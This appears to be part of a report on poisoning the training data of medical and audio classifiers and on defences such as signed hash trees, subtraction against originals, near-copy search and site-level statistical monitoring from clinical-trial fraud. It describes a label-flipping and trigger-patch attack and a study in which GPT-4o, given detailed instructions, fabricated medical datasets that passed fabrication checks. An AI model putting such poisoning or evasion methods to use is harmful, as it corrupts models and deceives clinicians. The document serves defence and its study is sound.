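Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, demonstrates an attack and proposes a chain of signatures that could stop it. The data were about 9,600 sound clips of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, 84% of them cars and fewer than 3% trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, or 0.5% of the dataset, and trained a small neural network on the result. The network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

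Dahme points out that an attack on one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. If 3% of clips are trucks, getting every truck wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most three percentage points. A table of accuracy by class would show the problem, provided the test labels are correct.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the attack than it seems. If the clean model had recognised the trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy didn't fall at all, so the clean model probably recognised few trucks. The 48 clips were also about a quarter of the 182 trucks in the training set, so "0.5%" understates how much of the class the attacker controlled. In a second version, Dahme added a small patch to the altered clips as a trigger. The model made the same mistake equally often with and without the patch, so this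 didn't demonstrate a working backdoor.

The proposed defence stores the hashes in a Merkle tree. For each clip, the software hashes together the identifier, the label, the hash of the audio file and the hash of the processed features. It then hashes these results in pairs and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. The team signs the root and publishes it in an append-only log, and the training software does not start if the data produce a different root.

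A Merkle tree also lets someone check a single record without seeing the others. For 200 recordings, the check takes eight additional hashes. This helps with a large shared archive, but a hospital could get most of the protection from a signed list of 200 hashes, with a copy held by someone outside the team.

Dahme calls cryptographic protection of this kind the only reliable defence against both attacks, but this is true only for tampering after the first signature. Dahme's potential attackers include a compromised labelling company, which could flip the 48 labels before signing them.

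### Subtracting the original

A hash reveals that a file has changed but not how. If the original is still available, the team can subtract it from the suspect file. Suppose someone has added a pulse of 10 microvolts to an EEG recording. Six consecutive samples might look like this, in microvolts:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | −35 | 48 | 20 | −61 | 7 |
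| Suspect file | 12 | −35 | 58 | 30 | −61 | 7 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the original recording from the suspect file removes the EEG that hides the pulse. This would work just as well on a trigger tailored to each recording, whatever the label. If the EEG machine still holds the originals, software could check all 200 recordings in minutes and would find six altered ones however faint the changes were.

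#### Searching for near-copies

Sometimes the team doesn't know which original to use. An attacker might download a recording from a public archive, add a pulse and submit it as a new patient's. The team can look for the source by correlating the suspect recording with every recording in the archive. It should also compare its own 200 recordings with one another, which takes 19,900 comparisons.

The medium pulse in the ERN attack added about 0.36% to the signal's variance, so an altered copy's correlation with its original would be 1/√1.0036, or 0.998. Long recordings of different people usually have correlations near zero. A fainter pulse is harder to see, but it raises the correlation further and so makes the copy easier to find.

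Before subtracting, the team has to line up the two recordings and match their scale. If x is the original and y the suspect recording, the difference is

r(t) = y(t) − a·x(t − d),

where the software chooses the delay d and the scale a that make the sum of r² as small as possible. Small mistakes matter. At 128 samples per second, an error of one sample leaves behind about half the height of a 10 Hz brain rhythm, which would bury the pulse. A scale that is 5% off leaves 5% of the EEG in the difference.

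Both recordings must also have the same filtering and reference electrode. If the suspect file has been filtered, the team can apply the same filter to the original before comparing them. Lossy compression leaves errors that could hide a very small change. The search is less reliable for one-second excerpts because two people's brain rhythms can match closely by chance over so short a time, especially when the software tries many delays.

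A match doesn't prove an attack, because a clinic may have exported one recording twice with different settings. The difference between the copies would then look like the effect of a filter rather than a row of pulses. Subtracting one copy from the other doesn't show who made the change, and it doesn't always show which copy came first, but dates and signatures may.

Near-copy search fails completely if the attacker started from a recording that nobody else has, or added the pulse while recording the patient. A literature search in December 2026 found no published test of the method on poisoned medical signals, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic.

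### Testing one contributor's records as a group

When there is no original to compare against, the team can check whether one contributor's records differ from everyone else's. Suppose a clinic supplied the records for four of the 20 patients. The team averages a feature, such as signal strength at 5 Hz, for each patient and measures the gap between the clinic's four patients and the other 16. It then does the same for every other possible group of four. If few of those groups have a gap as large, the clinic's records are unusual.

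There are 4,845 ways to choose four patients from 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or 0.02%. The minimum is 0.5% for a clinic with two patients and 5% for a clinic with one.

The test would reliably detect only a large difference at the clinic. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the clinic would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations of the normal variation between patients. This figure is for one feature chosen in advance, and testing many features would require an even larger difference.

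Comparing how often each annotator assigns the label "seizure" does little to reveal tampering. If two neurologists label 100 recordings each and one falsely changes six seizure labels, their shares of seizure labels differ by six percentage points, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about seven. It is better to have another neurologist relabel a random 40 of the 200 recordings, which have a 74% chance of including at least one of the six. Honest neurologists also disagree, so disagreements are more suspicious when they are concentrated in one person's work or in obvious cases.

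### Evidence from fraud in clinical trials

Clinical trials offer the best evidence on screening records by who supplied them, because some trials have contained real fraud. Central statistical monitoring uses many tests to compare each hospital or clinic in a trial with the others. Some versions use a mixed-effects model to estimate how much honest sites normally differ, then flag sites that differ by more.

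#### A trial with a known fraud

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalysed a stroke trial with 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre had enrolled 438 people, most of them real patients who never received the trial drugs. The analyst didn't know which centre it was or what had happened there. The software ran 838 tests on each centre and combined the results into one score.

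The analysis flagged five centres and ranked the fraudulent one second. That centre had reported no minor side effects, and its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little. Investigators had already found during the trial that its blood samples were mixtures taken from a few people. The centre ranked first had done nothing wrong and was flagged because its patients were older and sicker.

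De Viron and colleagues repeated the analysis with less data. The software could have flagged the fraud by May 1991, about a year before the trial's organisers began a detailed check. By then the centre had enrolled 205 patients, ten times as many as in the hospital's whole dataset. With only 163 patients, the centre did not reach the cut-off. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. The analysis also used a finished, cleaned database, which may have made the fraud easier to find.

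#### Detection and false-alarm rates

The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* collected 30 reports on such methods. Only eight reported a detection or false-alarm rate or gave enough information to calculate one. The table combines some of the review's figures with those from the stroke trial.

| Test | Sites with fabricated data flagged | Other sites flagged |
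|---|---|---|
| Stroke trial, real fraud | 1 of 1 | 4 of 59 |
| Lung disease trial, data fabricated by physicians | 6 of 7 | 39 of 171 |
| O'Kelly, data fabricated with physicians' help | 1 of 3 | 1 of 19 |
| Heart disease trial with no known fraud | – | 2 of 180 |

The lung disease trial is the most relevant to small projects because its sites averaged about nine patients each. Monitoring flagged 45 sites, including six of the seven altered ones, but the other 39 were unaltered. In a smaller version of the same trial, it found three of the seven altered sites and wrongly flagged eight others.

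The heart disease result looks much better, but the method scored only sites with at least 20 patients. *Central statistical monitoring*, which introduced the method, also reports that the independent test could measure only false alarms because that trial contained no fabricated data.

Inspecting only the flagged sites can make a method seem better than it is. In one study in the review, monitors visited both flagged and unflagged sites, and found serious problems at 37 of 42 flagged sites and 34 of 42 unflagged ones. Most of those problems were probably poor practice rather than fraud.

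#### Small sites

In *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha (2026) planted errors in data from 15 completed trials. They did 100 runs per trial and altered the data from three sites in each run, for example by shifting the values, repeating them or making each one depend on the last. They compared three ways of scoring sites.

Simply comparing site averages caught the most altered sites but raised many false alarms. A test that used only the ranking of values raised almost none but missed more altered sites, partly because about a fifth of the sites had fewer than three patients. The mixed-effects model gave the best balance between catching altered sites and avoiding false alarms, but it found fewer than half of the altered sites when the change affected how successive values were related or the overall shape of the data. Those changes most resemble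 a subtle alteration to a signal. Tiikkainen and colleagues describe the changes they planted as extreme.

Small groups can also produce more false alarms than the cut-off implies. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* tested a rule that flags whole trials whose results vary by an unusual amount. In simulated honest trials where the treatment had no effect, the rule flagged about 7% of trials with 20 patients per group and less than 1% of those with 250. A three-standard-deviation cut-off should flag about 0.3%.

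#### Natural differences between sites

Before their test, Tiikkainen and colleagues removed the natural differences between sites by assigning patients to new sites at random. Real sites differ, and the researchers report that many anomalies found in practice come from differences in patients or in permitted ways of collecting data. In EEG data, a different amplifier, electrode cap or mix of diagnoses could also cause anomalies. To check the amplifier, the team could ask the clinic to record a known test signal.

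Having few sites makes this worse, because the team can't tell how much honest sites normally vary. Wang, Schuette and Kam, in *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*, say their software works best with at least ten sites and can't detect a problem that affects all the data. De Viron and colleagues recommend at least five, and warn that the method may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data, a limit that a clinic with four of the hospital's 20 patients reaches.

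#### Fabricated data and altered data

People who invent data tend to make them too regular, which is how the stroke centre stood out, but adding a faint pulse to real recordings preserves all their natural variation. The detection rates from clinical trials are therefore probably too optimistic for this kind of poisoning, though they may be a fair guide for invented rows in a table of measurements.

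Invented data are becoming harder to recognise. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o make up results for fictional eye studies. In 12 basic datasets, 103 of 304 checks found signs of fabrication, such as first visits at weekends or names that didn't match the patient's sex. After the researchers gave the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs, only 14 of 304 checks found any, and four of the 12 new datasets passed as authentic. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are considerably more capable.

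### What a small project can afford

A computer can hash 200 recordings in minutes, and comparing them with the originals takes little longer. Most of the work is managing the signing keys and finding the originals. Reviewing all 200 recordings by eye would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Since people often miss faint changes, some of that time might be better spent checking that each file matches an appointment, a machine and a technician.

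Privacy rules can make it harder to trace a recording. A public archive normally removes names, so the hospital can't ask the patient to return or check whether two recordings came from one person. Abtahi and colleagues say that US and EU privacy law both allow some analysis across patients within a health system for security, but that most institutions avoid large-scale analysis of identifiable records. They describe the rules as practical hurdles, not absolute barriers.

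The clinic can keep the names and originals, compare them with the training files itself, and report only which files differ. It can also send hashes of the recordings, from which nobody could reconstruct the EEG. It shouldn't send hashes of names or patient numbers, because an outsider could hash every likely name or number and look for matches. All of this assumes that the clinic is honest, so if it is under suspicion, someone independent has to see the originals.

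### Official guidance and law

In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST warns that filters work better when an attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and are less effective against stealthy poisoning. It recommends access controls and records of where data came from, and advises anyone who publishes data for download to publish hashes too. The guidance is voluntary. The March 2025 edition was still current in December 2026, with a correction to one page pending.

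The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices lists data poisoning among the security threats that manufacturers should consider. The final version apparently hadn't come out by December 2026. The FDA has it on its B-list of planned guidance, which it will publish if resources allow.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further by legally requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't prescribe a particular filter or detection rate. The Act is in force, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, probably to August 2028. A model that the hospital builds and uses solely for scientific research is exempt.
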